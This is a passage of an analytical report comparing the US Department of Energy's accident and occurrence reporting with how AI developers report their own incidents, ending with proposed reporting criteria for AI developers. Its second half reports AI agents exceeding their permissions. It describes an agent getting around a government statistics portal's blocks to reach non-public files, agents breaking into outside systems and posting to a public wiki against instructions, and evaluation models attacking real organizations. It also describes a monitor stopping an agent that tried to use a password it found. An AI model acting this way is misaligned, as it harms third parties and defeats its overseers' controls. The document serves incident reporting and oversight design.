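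The board's criticism is fair, although the white paper probably looked less decisive in 2009 than it does in hindsight, since managers receive many papers with recommendations. This one came from the head of the safety committee, concerned a specific item in storage, and made a claim that managers could check against records.

The workers also noticed the problem themselves. They stopped when they saw the labels, as DOE's human performance training teaches, but were then told to continue. The site's rules did not require the supervisor and manager to consult other experts before letting the work go on. After the release, the workers stayed for nearly four minutes, until they heard an alarm.

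More reports would probably not have prevented this accident. The main warnings the board identifies (a logbook, a white paper and the records of failed plates) were already on the site, but the contractor had no rule that required anyone to respond to them. The board asked the contractor to revise how managers handle new information that affects a safety analysis, which addresses that failure directly.

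### Los Alamos, 2000: similar accidents before and after

In 2000, seven workers at Los Alamos received significant doses of radiation, and four needed immediate medical attention. GAO reports that the investigators blamed the laboratory for not taking appropriate corrective action after similar accidents. Managers there had actual accidents to act on, rather than a warning they had to interpret.

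Contamination continued after 2000. In August 2003, two workers in a storage room at the Plutonium Facility received doses when plutonium-238 escaped from a degraded package containing plutonium residues and cellulose material (Department of Energy, *Type B Accident Investigation*, 2003).

Much later, NNSA cited the current contractor, Triad, for a series of nuclear safety events at the facility between February and July 2021 (National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023)). ExchangeMonitor's *LANL contractor cited by NNSA for series of plutonium facility safety violations* (2023) counted at least four incidents. In October 2023 NNSA issued a second notice, over a release from a glovebox system in January 2022 (National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023)). The Department of Energy also lists an enforcement case about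 a series of contamination events between August 2023 and June 2025 in Technical Area 55, where the facility stands.

The list does not show that Los Alamos learned nothing in 25 years. The facility handles plutonium every day, so some contamination is likely even with good practice. The events also had different causes, and a laboratory could fix all its glovebox problems and still have a package fail. The contractor has changed as well. Without counts of the hours worked with plutonium, or of the events that shared a cause, the list cannot show whether the risk rose or fell.

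The finding about the 2000 accident is much stronger because the investigators compared that accident with the earlier ones and found that the laboratory had not properly corrected the problem.

### What oversight reviews found about corrective actions

For its 2007 report on the three weapons laboratories, GAO reviewed nearly 100 accident investigations, inspections and other assessments issued since 2000. It counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses in that time, none of them fatal, and grouped the contributing factors into three areas: lax attitudes toward safety procedures, weaknesses in identifying and correcting problems, and poor oversight by NNSA's site offices.

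GAO also found that NNSA had no way to tell whether its efforts to improve safety were working. A 2003 DOE directive required improvement programs to measure their results, but GAO found little sign that NNSA or its contractors were following it. Their measures mostly tracked process. For example, a laboratory might count how many managers had finished a safety course instead of how many people were still getting hurt.

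NNSA generally agreed with GAO's facts and recommendations but thought the report lacked context. According to Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007), Michael Kane of NNSA wrote that the facts were "favorably impressive" given the number of employees, the years covered and the hazards of the work. He had a point, because GAO's count of nearly 60 is not a rate. But his argument was about how safe the laboratories were, while GAO was asking whether the improvement programs had made a difference, and even a very safe laboratory could be wasting money on a program that has no effect.

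In Claims Journal's *GAO* (2007), a Los Alamos spokesman said the laboratory had cut incidents and injuries by 30% in fiscal 2007. That figure is a count, which would also fall if the workforce shrank or people reported less, and it does not show that any program caused the drop.

GAO later reviewed a DOE reform that combined or eliminated safety requirements considered unclear or duplicative. According to Safety+Health's *Better analysis of DOE safety reforms needed, GAO says*, GAO again found that the benefits were unclear and that DOE had not fully addressed some safety concerns. GAO recommended that DOE analyse the costs and benefits of its reforms.

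In Idaho, the accident board found that DOE's Facility Representative was good at spotting weaknesses and telling managers about them. The contractor had also noticeably increased its own assessments. But these reviews had not found and corrected enough problems to improve performance significantly. The board recommended more mentoring for the people who did them.

DOE sometimes rewards corrective actions before anyone can know whether they work. NNSA waived $412,500 in penalties for Sandia's 2011 explosion because of the corrective actions the laboratory had taken (Jacobson 2014, *Sandia Not Penalized for 2011 Explosion at Plasma Materials Test Facility*). NNSA also compared the explosion to a 2008 sled accident at Sandia, which raises the question of what the laboratory changed after the earlier accident.

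A year after the waiver, NNSA cited Sandia again, over a lithium-ion battery fire and a detonator accident (National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015)). This does not prove the earlier corrective actions failed. These events may have happened before the changes took hold, since NNSA took nearly three years to issue the notice for the explosion. A waiver is still a sensible incentive because it gives a contractor more reason to spend money on repairs than on lawyers, but it would be better if NNSA held back part of it until somebody had checked, a year or two later, that the repairs worked.

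### Hazardous energy reports, fiscal 2022 to 2025

These are DOE's counts of hazardous energy reports for the last four fiscal years, with their share of all reports:

| Fiscal year | Hazardous energy reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 171 | 947 | 18% |
| 2023 | 191 | 1,104 | 17% |
| 2024 | 225 | 1,059 | 21% |
| 2025 | 204 | 917 | 22% |

The number of hazardous energy reports rose by 32% in two years and then fell by 9%. The rise is larger than chance would normally produce, but the fall could easily be chance. Hazardous energy reports also became a larger share of all reports, mostly because sites filed more of them. All other reports fell only from 776 in fiscal 2022 to 713 in fiscal 2025.

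These figures give no sign that DOE's lessons on electrical safety reduced the number of events. The 163 electrical events in DOE's 2020 safety notice amount to roughly 180 a year, and the later series averages 198. The comparison is rough because the later figures also include events involving steam, pressure and moving machinery, and because sites were under pandemic restrictions for part of the time in between.

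A higher count could be good news, because the series combines reports of workers touching a live source with reports of workers finding one and leaving it alone. For example, if the 171 reports in 2022 were 50 contacts and 121 discoveries, and the 204 in 2025 were 30 contacts and 174 discoveries, workers would be getting fewer shocks and finding more faults in time, although the total rose by 19%. If contacts had instead risen from 50 to 80, the same total would be alarming. DOE's summary does not separate contacts from discoveries.

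The series cannot show why the numbers changed. A safety manager would learn more from the number of contacts per million hours of electrical work and a record of which sites changed their procedures and when.

Serious electrical accidents have continued. In August 2026, DOE told Triad it would investigate an injury at Los Alamos from an arc flash, an explosive discharge of electricity through the air (Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)).

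### Sandia's tritium shots

The Z Machine at Sandia sends very large pulses of electric current through small targets. When the target contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, the shot can release many neutrons, so staff keep people outside a marked boundary. Sandia carried out three tritium shots, on 24 April, 30 April and 5 June 2024, as Bullen (2025) told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in *Sandia National Laboratories (SNL) Report for December 2024*. Each followed an approved work plan and used an extended boundary that staff had approved under local procedures.

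After the June shot, readings from radiation monitors in the work area suggested a possible exposure outside the boundary. The contractor estimated the doses with several computer codes for neutrons, most of which indicated a possible exposure above the allowable limit at 20 locations outside the boundary.

In December 2024 DOE announced an investigation (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia*, 2024). On 16 October 2026 NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation under the radiation protection rules (Occupational Health & Safety, *Nuclear Agency Issues Preliminary Notice Over Unplanned Radiation Doses to Lab Workers*, 2026).

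In 2002, DOE sent Oak Ridge National Laboratory an enforcement letter about a similar problem, after several people were exposed to unexpected radiation during startup tests of an ion source (Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2002)). The general lesson is to measure radiation outside the boundary whenever a machine is operated in a new way. But the letter came 22 years earlier and concerned a different kind of machine, so it is weak evidence that Sandia missed a known lesson.

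The laboratory's own April shots would have been a much better source. If staff had measured the doses outside the boundary after each one, they might have discovered before June that the boundary was too small. They would have had to read the monitors in time, though, and if the June shot produced many more neutrons than the other two, the earlier measurements might have looked fine.

### Oak Ridge's promethium vial

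On 4 August 2025, a glass vial burst inside a fume hood at Oak Ridge and contaminated five workers. The vial held nitric acid, about 200 millicuries of radioactive promethium-147, immersion oil and leftover ligands (chemicals that bind to metals). One person had contamination on the neck, head and face, and three others had it on the soles of their shoes. DOE sent the contractor, UT-Battelle, an enforcement letter on 20 November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Energy Department Flags Hazard and Training Concerns After Promethium Vial Bursts* (2026).

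Staff had switched from open beakers to a small sealed vial for this work. Nobody recognized that the switch changed the hazard, so it did not trigger a new hazard analysis. The safety summary for the work did not treat gas build-up or a burst vial as credible. The task also had no formal procedure or training.

The hazard was well known. Nitric acid can react with organic material and give off gas, which escapes from a beaker but builds up pressure in a sealed vial. In a famous 2014 case, a DOE waste drum containing nitrate salts and an organic absorbent burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. A chemist at Oak Ridge who thought about a sealed container would probably have seen the danger, but the laboratory's process did not prompt anyone to think about it.

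This was a failure to apply knowledge. It is unclear whether it was also a failure of reporting, because there is no public evidence that an earlier occurrence report about a sealed vial had reached the team. A written lesson about waste drums might not have helped, since people working with a few millilitres of liquid would not expect it to apply to them.

A fire at the Savannah River Site on 28 October 2026 followed a similar course. Workers were removing residue from filters when the residue reacted and caught fire. They had done this before with small amounts, but that day they used "orders of magnitude greater quantities", according to a Safety Board report quoted in La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. The fire suppression system did not put the fire out, and it burned for 45 minutes.

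In both cases people changed one feature of a familiar task and treated it as the same task. A lesson from Oak Ridge would have been much more useful at Savannah River if it had been about changes of this kind in general rather than about promethium. DOE's letter to Oak Ridge came three weeks after the fire and more than fifteen months after the vial burst. Sandia's notice took 28 months. Enforcement can make a contractor fix its own procedures, but it is too slow to warn other sites, which need the occurrence report or a lesson written within weeks.

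Contractors do use enforcement cases as lessons. At EFCOG's *Regulatory & Enforcement Technical Subgroup Spring Meeting 2026* (2026), someone from Triad moderated a lessons-learned session that included consent orders, which are settlements between DOE and a contractor. One such order, the Department of Energy's *Consent Order WCO-2025-01* (2025), concerns a worker hurt at Oak Ridge in an accident with a telehandler, a forklift with a telescopic arm. In July 2026 DOE sent Triad a letter about a telehandler injury at Los Alamos (Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)).

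Los Alamos may have missed a lesson from the Oak Ridge accident, but only if its own accident came later and had a similar cause. The Oak Ridge telehandler had a truss boom and the Los Alamos one had a hopper, so the precautions for one attachment may not cover the other.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the cases from strongest to weakest evidence, based on how directly each one connects a report or warning to what people did next.

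| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho plutonium accident, 2011 | Managers received a specific warning twice and did not act | A single accident |
| Los Alamos radiation accident, 2000 | The laboratory had not properly corrected the causes of similar accidents | A single accident |
| GAO's review of the weapons laboratories, 2007 | Corrective actions were often weak, and NNSA could not tell which programs worked | Many of the reviewed documents were about known problems |
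| Laser eye injuries, 2001 to 2011 | DOE's notices on eyewear may have prevented injuries | Seven injuries, and other changes at the same time |
| Oak Ridge vial, 2025 | Staff missed a known chemical hazard after a small change | No sign that an earlier report had reached them |
| Sandia tritium shots, 2024 | Staff may have missed a chance to learn from the first two shots | Unclear what the April measurements showed |
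| Sandia laser reports, 2005 to 2011 | Reports may have led managers to stop interlock bypasses | No recorded action, and chance could explain the drop |
| Hazardous energy reports, fiscal 2022 to 2025 | Sites still report many such events | No link to any action, and contacts are mixed with discoveries |

The top three rows all describe failures, which reflects how DOE collects evidence as well as how its sites behave. If a laboratory receives 200 warnings a year, acts properly on 198 and has an accident because of one of the other two, investigators will write a long report about that one. The 198 will appear, if anywhere, as closed items in a local database. The Idaho and Los Alamos cases show that a site can have the information it needs and still have an accident, but not how often this happens.

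## What do AI developers report about their own incidents today?

As of December 2026, the leading AI developers have written procedures for handling incidents, and laws in California and the European Union require them to report some of the worst ones. But most of what the public knows about incidents has come from posts that companies chose to publish or stories that journalists broke. The most detailed accounts are about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

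### Reporting inside the companies

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers a wider range of events than the law does. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or its own review of activity. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to tell. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact. The framework's section on incidents leaves definitions, severity levels and internal deadlines to the plan. A separate plan covers cybersecurity.

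A DOE contractor calls its Facility Representative before investigating, whereas OpenAI investigates first and then decides whether it must report the incident outside the company. OpenAI uses the findings to write any such report "within the required deadlines". It may also hold a retrospective "if needed" to record what it learned, so learning is optional, as it is for most DOE occurrences.

OpenAI added a second route on 16 September 2026 with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. As Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes it, any employee may flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Each case goes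 on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, which may include notifying outsiders, there is no fixed timetable.

The cases most likely to have harmed people outside OpenAI therefore have no deadline. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs more investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI called the framework a first step and said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

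Six reports came out with the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that. Readers learned of this about eleven months later. In another, from April 2026, a group of AI agents was supposed to use only local files, and one of them put files on the public internet to share them with the others. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

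OpenAI's policy on raising concerns deals with misconduct by people. Its examples include bypassing access controls and unauthorized disclosure to third parties, such as leaks to the media. An employee who sees a model bypass access controls can flag it under the misalignment framework, but may break the rules by telling a reporter.

That conflict became public in September, in a case where OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own posts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not address the claim about executives. That claim is hard to assess from anonymous testimony and a partial denial, but staff who believed it would have had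 a reason not to report the next case.

Anthropic's practice can be seen mainly in its account of its own incidents, discussed below. In its October 2024 safety policy, the company also promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on the most serious risks, to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and not to retaliate.

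### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test for this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
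| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | After amendment, largely follows California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models | Code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | EU's AI Office and national authorities |
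| White House accord | Six companies signed it in September 2026; voluntary | None in press accounts, which describe internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in press accounts | None in press accounts |

A reporting deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from discovery, as DOE's first deadline does. In New York, a developer could take three weeks to decide whether something was an incident and still meet the 72-hour deadline, unless the regulator objects to the delay.

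These definitions are all narrow by DOE's standards. DOE rates even a mild electric shock "High". In California, an incident usually requires an injury or a link to catastrophic risk, broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None has a catch-all like DOE's "management concern".

The wiki incident shows a gap in reporting rules. OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* countered that OpenAI had signed one, the EU code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. But the article acknowledged that the wiki, an unused website full of agents' posts, fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

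### An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model, never meant for release, on research questions it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, blocked some of the model's requests, the model got around the restrictions and reached files that were not public. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

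OpenAI acknowledged the June access in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), dates the discovery to mid-August. The more exact dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in Australian time:

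- On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m., the agent got into the portal. An earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident. It was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July.
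- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's security staff saw the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes him as "deeply disappointed" by the delay. He also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the agent.

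The email went to a mailbox where members of the public report security weaknesses. This was probably routine, since OpenAI's policy for disclosing flaws in other people's software is generally to follow the recipient's own reporting procedure, often by writing to a security email address. That procedure suits a researcher who has noticed a bug, but here OpenAI's own system had already used the weakness, and a shared mailbox checked once a day was a poor way to receive that news. Services Australia also classed the incident as low impact, which may be why news of it took eight more days to reach the prime minister's office.

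OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The notice it sent after the extra four weeks was still not fully reliable. The 10 September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. By 28 September, OpenAI's statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The two statements may refer to different kinds of credentials. If they don't, the email and the briefing were wrong on an important point.

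OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome this.

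### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to a total of three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April.

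The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Most of the time the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older model carried on.

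Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and identified all three incidents on 24 July. It notified the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed anything.

The account is somewhat like a DOE barrier analysis. It lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as testing every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the runs live. Anthropic cites "a blameless postmortem culture", which is close to what DOE calls a just culture. But Anthropic also argues in the post that its incidents were mainly operational failures and less a matter of model alignment than OpenAI's was. That may be correct, since an open connection is a different problem from a model that breaks out of a closed one. Still, Anthropic has an interest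 in that diagnosis, and outside readers could check only part of it. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluation organization, would have access to all of them.

By early September Anthropic had also added real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

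### The developers' delays against DOE's clock

| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, earliest incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | April |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public knew | 24 September | 30 July |
| Event to discovery | At most 54 days | 85 to 114 days |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 3 days |
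| Event to public knowledge | 97 days | 91 to 120 days |

Anthropic took longer than the other company to notice its incidents but much less time to tell anyone about them, so the two companies' total delays were about the same.

Under DOE's rules for a High or Low occurrence, a contractor that learned of an event on 12 August would have had to call DOE within four hours. For a High occurrence, it would also have had to submit a written report by 14 August and a final report by 11 October. OpenAI's email would have been 29 days late as a first notice and a month early as a final report. DOE avoids the choice Kwon described between speed and accuracy by requiring a quick notice first and a final report later. Anthropic's three days, which included a weekend, would also have missed the four-hour limit.

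The comparison is unfair to the developers in one respect, because ORPS excludes most security events. OpenAI's counterparts at DOE would probably not have had to meet the ORPS deadlines if a computer program at their laboratory had got into a foreign statistics portal. The deadlines still show how quickly an organization can give a first warning about a fire or an electric shock.

A DOE contractor also knows in advance that it must call its Facility Representative. OpenAI has no such overseer, and it had to warn a party it did not know. It had to work out whom to tell, and the first contact it chose took a day and a half to open the message.

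DOE's reporting clock also would not have shortened the wait before discovery, since the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare incident would not count. OpenAI uses its own models to help search around 50 petabytes of records, and it is unclear whether a company becomes "aware" when software flags a run or when a person reads the flag. If thousands of flags are waiting for a human reader, those two dates could be weeks apart.

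The developers compare well with DOE in telling the public about incidents. Anthropic published a detailed account within a week of finding its incidents. DOE has closed its reports to the public, and outsiders mostly learn of accidents from enforcement notices, which can take more than a year to appear.

### Near misses

No public system seems to collect near misses from AI developers. The closest is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, which sorts events into "incidents", where harm occurred, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The monitor relies on press articles and uses AI to write its explanations, and its hazards are often not events. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies a company's warning about its future products as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight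 Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classifies an internal reorganization the same way. Neither describes a near miss, and in DOE's terms both are at most conditions of concern.

OpenAI's six misalignment reports come closer to DOE-style reporting, because several describe models that broke instructions without doing much damage. One of the Australian cases included a close call at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents tried and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI mentioned this attempt because the company was already explaining itself to the Australian government. The attempt would not count as a near miss under DOE's definition, since the access controls worked as a barrier.

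Unlike ORPS, Anthropic's post gives a total to compare its incidents with. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the post doesn't count the runs in which a model reached the internet and touched nothing, or attacked a real system and failed. There were probably more than six of those, and counting them would show how much luck was involved.

OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki episode because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Before 2017, by contrast, DOE required contractors to report recurring problems. A second case of known behaviour adds little new information about the behaviour, but it is good evidence of whether the first fix worked.

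### What outsiders cannot see

The public cannot tell how often these incidents happen. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how often such cases occur. The company chooses which cases to publish, so a rise in their number could mean that its models got worse, that it searched more thoroughly, or that it published more of what it found. DOE's counts have a similar weakness, but DOE at least defines the reporting criteria that contractors are supposed to apply.

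Most affected organizations also remain unidentified. OpenAI said in October that it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide. It has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them. A journalist can find a case that left traces on a public website, as the wiki case did, but is unlikely to find one that left traces only in a private company's logs.

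A developer's statement that it found no incidents is hard to interpret without knowing where it looked. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Its July review covered cybersecurity evaluations, but the Medicare breach happened during ordinary research questions, so that review alone could not have found a similar case. Anthropic may have searched more widely since. Other developers have disclosed less. The Indian Express lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among those that reported misalignment incidents months after they happened. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, may not have searched, or may have decided not to disclose them.

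Reports made under the law will not fill these gaps soon. Those made under the EU code go to officials and are not published. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents reported to it, which should give the first official count. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents would not clearly qualify for that summary under the state's definition, because nobody was hurt and the agents got past other organizations' controls.

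## Which parts of the DOE system could an AI developer use?

An AI developer could adopt much of DOE's system by writing an internal policy with the same reporting criteria, deadlines, report levels and open category for concerns. It would have to change DOE's near-miss definition, which leaves out events that matter a great deal to a company relying on automated safeguards. The rest depends on people outside the company, such as an official who receives notices or rivals who share lessons.

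*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care, to see what could be adopted for AI. It does not assess whether reporting would be worthwhile for AI, but its cases are a useful check on DOE's experience.

### Written criteria or judgment

When contractors disagreed about one of DOE's written criteria, DOE could settle the disagreement by adding a definition. Vague rules are harder to fix. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the US car safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers, and one later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

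An exact rule also fails if its exemption is badly chosen. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

An AI developer has few numerical limits to borrow, but it can write reporting criteria based on permissions instead. This requires someone to list the folders, network addresses and accounts an agent may use before a test begins. The developer can then usually tell from logs whether the agent went outside that list.

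The criteria should also apply regardless of what the model believed about its situation. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme proposed in August 2026 by an alliance of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, takes the same approach. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), its draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would have to report an incident even if the model's belief that its target was simulated might explain it. That rule would cover the three break-ins Anthropic found in its own tests.

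At DOE, the Facility Manager applies the criteria. This can also be a person responsible for a program or activity, so the nearest equivalent at an AI developer is whoever leads a training run or an evaluation. That person also answers for the schedule, so it is worth copying Berkeley Lab's rule that safety staff must confirm the decision.

### When the clock starts

A developer should count its reporting deadline from when it becomes aware of an incident, as DOE does, but it has to define awareness for incidents that monitoring software detects first. If awareness begins when the software raises a flag, staff will miss the deadline for every flag that waits overnight. If it begins only when a person reads the flag, the company can postpone the deadline by leaving flags unread.

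One compromise is to start the clock when a person first reads a flag and limit how long a flag may wait to be read, say four hours for the most serious kind and a week for the least. A developer's systems can automatically record the times of the event, the flag and the first reading, whereas DOE has to trust the discovery time that the contractor enters. The developer would still need to define each time exactly. The European Commission's draft template for AI incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that "end date" could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.

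The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objects to short deadlines in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that reports will be premature and unreliable if a deadline assumes that the company has already found the root cause.

That is a good reason to leave causes out of the first report, as DOE does. Wei and Heim suggest the same staged approach for severe AI incidents, in which the company sends an early notice and can amend it later.

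### Report levels

DOE's fixed levels mean that a manager doesn't have to argue about severity in the middle of the night, but they are a poor guide to which events to investigate. A developer could keep three levels for notification and choose its investigations separately. DOE already tells Facility Managers to consider the "significance or potential significance" of an event when they decide how to investigate it, and with AI the potential significance is often greater than the actual significance. For example, an agent that uploads a harmless text file to a public website has done no damage, but it could have uploaded a customer database by the same route.

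The company could also investigate a random sample of its less serious events, perhaps one in twenty, to learn which causes are common, something DOE's reports cannot show.

### An open criterion for concerns

Almost a fifth of the reports that DOE's sites filed in fiscal 2018 to 2025 were management concerns, the open category for events that the other criteria miss. DOE had been refining its list of criteria since 1990, so a developer's first list will probably miss more. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technical method from before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most AI incidents under "other". A developer could therefore track the share of reports in its open category, and when that share grows, somebody should read those reports and write new criteria.

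An AI developer can collect concerns and leave them out of any figures it shares. The Frontier Model Forum objects to open-ended definitions because each company will interpret them differently, which makes the data hard to compare. DOE's sites have the same problem, but it affects only comparisons.

DOE's version needs one change because it leaves the Facility Manager or line management to judge whether an event is a concern. A worker whose manager is not worried has no criterion for reporting it. A developer could let any employee file a concern and let managers add comments but not delete it.

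### A blocked action that DOE would not call a near miss

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent before release by having it repair a faulty program. The agent may read and change files in one folder but may not use the network. It finds a password for the company's software package server in a configuration file and issues a command to upload its work to that server. A monitor (a second model that reads each command before it runs) blocks the command and pauses the test.

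Even if the developer widened DOE's near-miss criterion from injuries to harm of any kind, the event would not qualify, because the monitor was a barrier that worked. The company would record no near miss, even though its test had shown that the agent could reach a password and would use it.

DOE can rate an event as a High occurrence even when the protection worked. A fire that sets off automatic sprinklers is a High occurrence. So is the activation of a "safety class" system, which protects the public from hazards at a nuclear facility, if an actual unsafe condition triggered it. DOE does not explain the rule, but the reason is probably that something has already gone wrong by the time these protections have to act.

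A developer could similarly define a near miss as an event in which a model took or attempted an action outside its permissions and either luck or a control prevented harm. The level of the event would depend on how many controls were still working. DOE's criterion on criticality accidents already uses such a count.

### Sample criteria

The criteria below are this reference's own illustration and do not describe any company's policy.

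| Code | Level | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | High | A model reads, changes or sends data on an outside organization's system without that organization's permission |
| H2 | High | A model disables or alters its monitoring or logs without an instruction to do so |
| H3 | High | A control stops an action outside the model's permissions, and no other working control would have stopped it |
| L1 | Low | A model completes an action outside its permissions, and the effects stay within the developer's own systems |
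| L2 | Low | A control stops an action outside the model's permissions, and exactly one other working control would have stopped it |
| L3 | Low | A control on the test's written list is off or faulty for more than an hour while the test continues |
| I1 | Informational | A control stops an action outside the model's permissions, and at least two other working controls would have stopped it |
| I2 | Informational | A model reports a violation, its own or another model's, that staff cannot confirm or rule out from the logs |
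| I3 | Informational | An employee considers any other event or pattern worth attention |

An AI developer could use DOE's deadlines and start the clock when a person first reads the alert. In the example, an engineer reads the alert at 16:40, so the company has until 18:40 to categorize the event. The team believes the firewall would also have stopped the upload, categorizes the event as L2, and calls its outside contact that evening.

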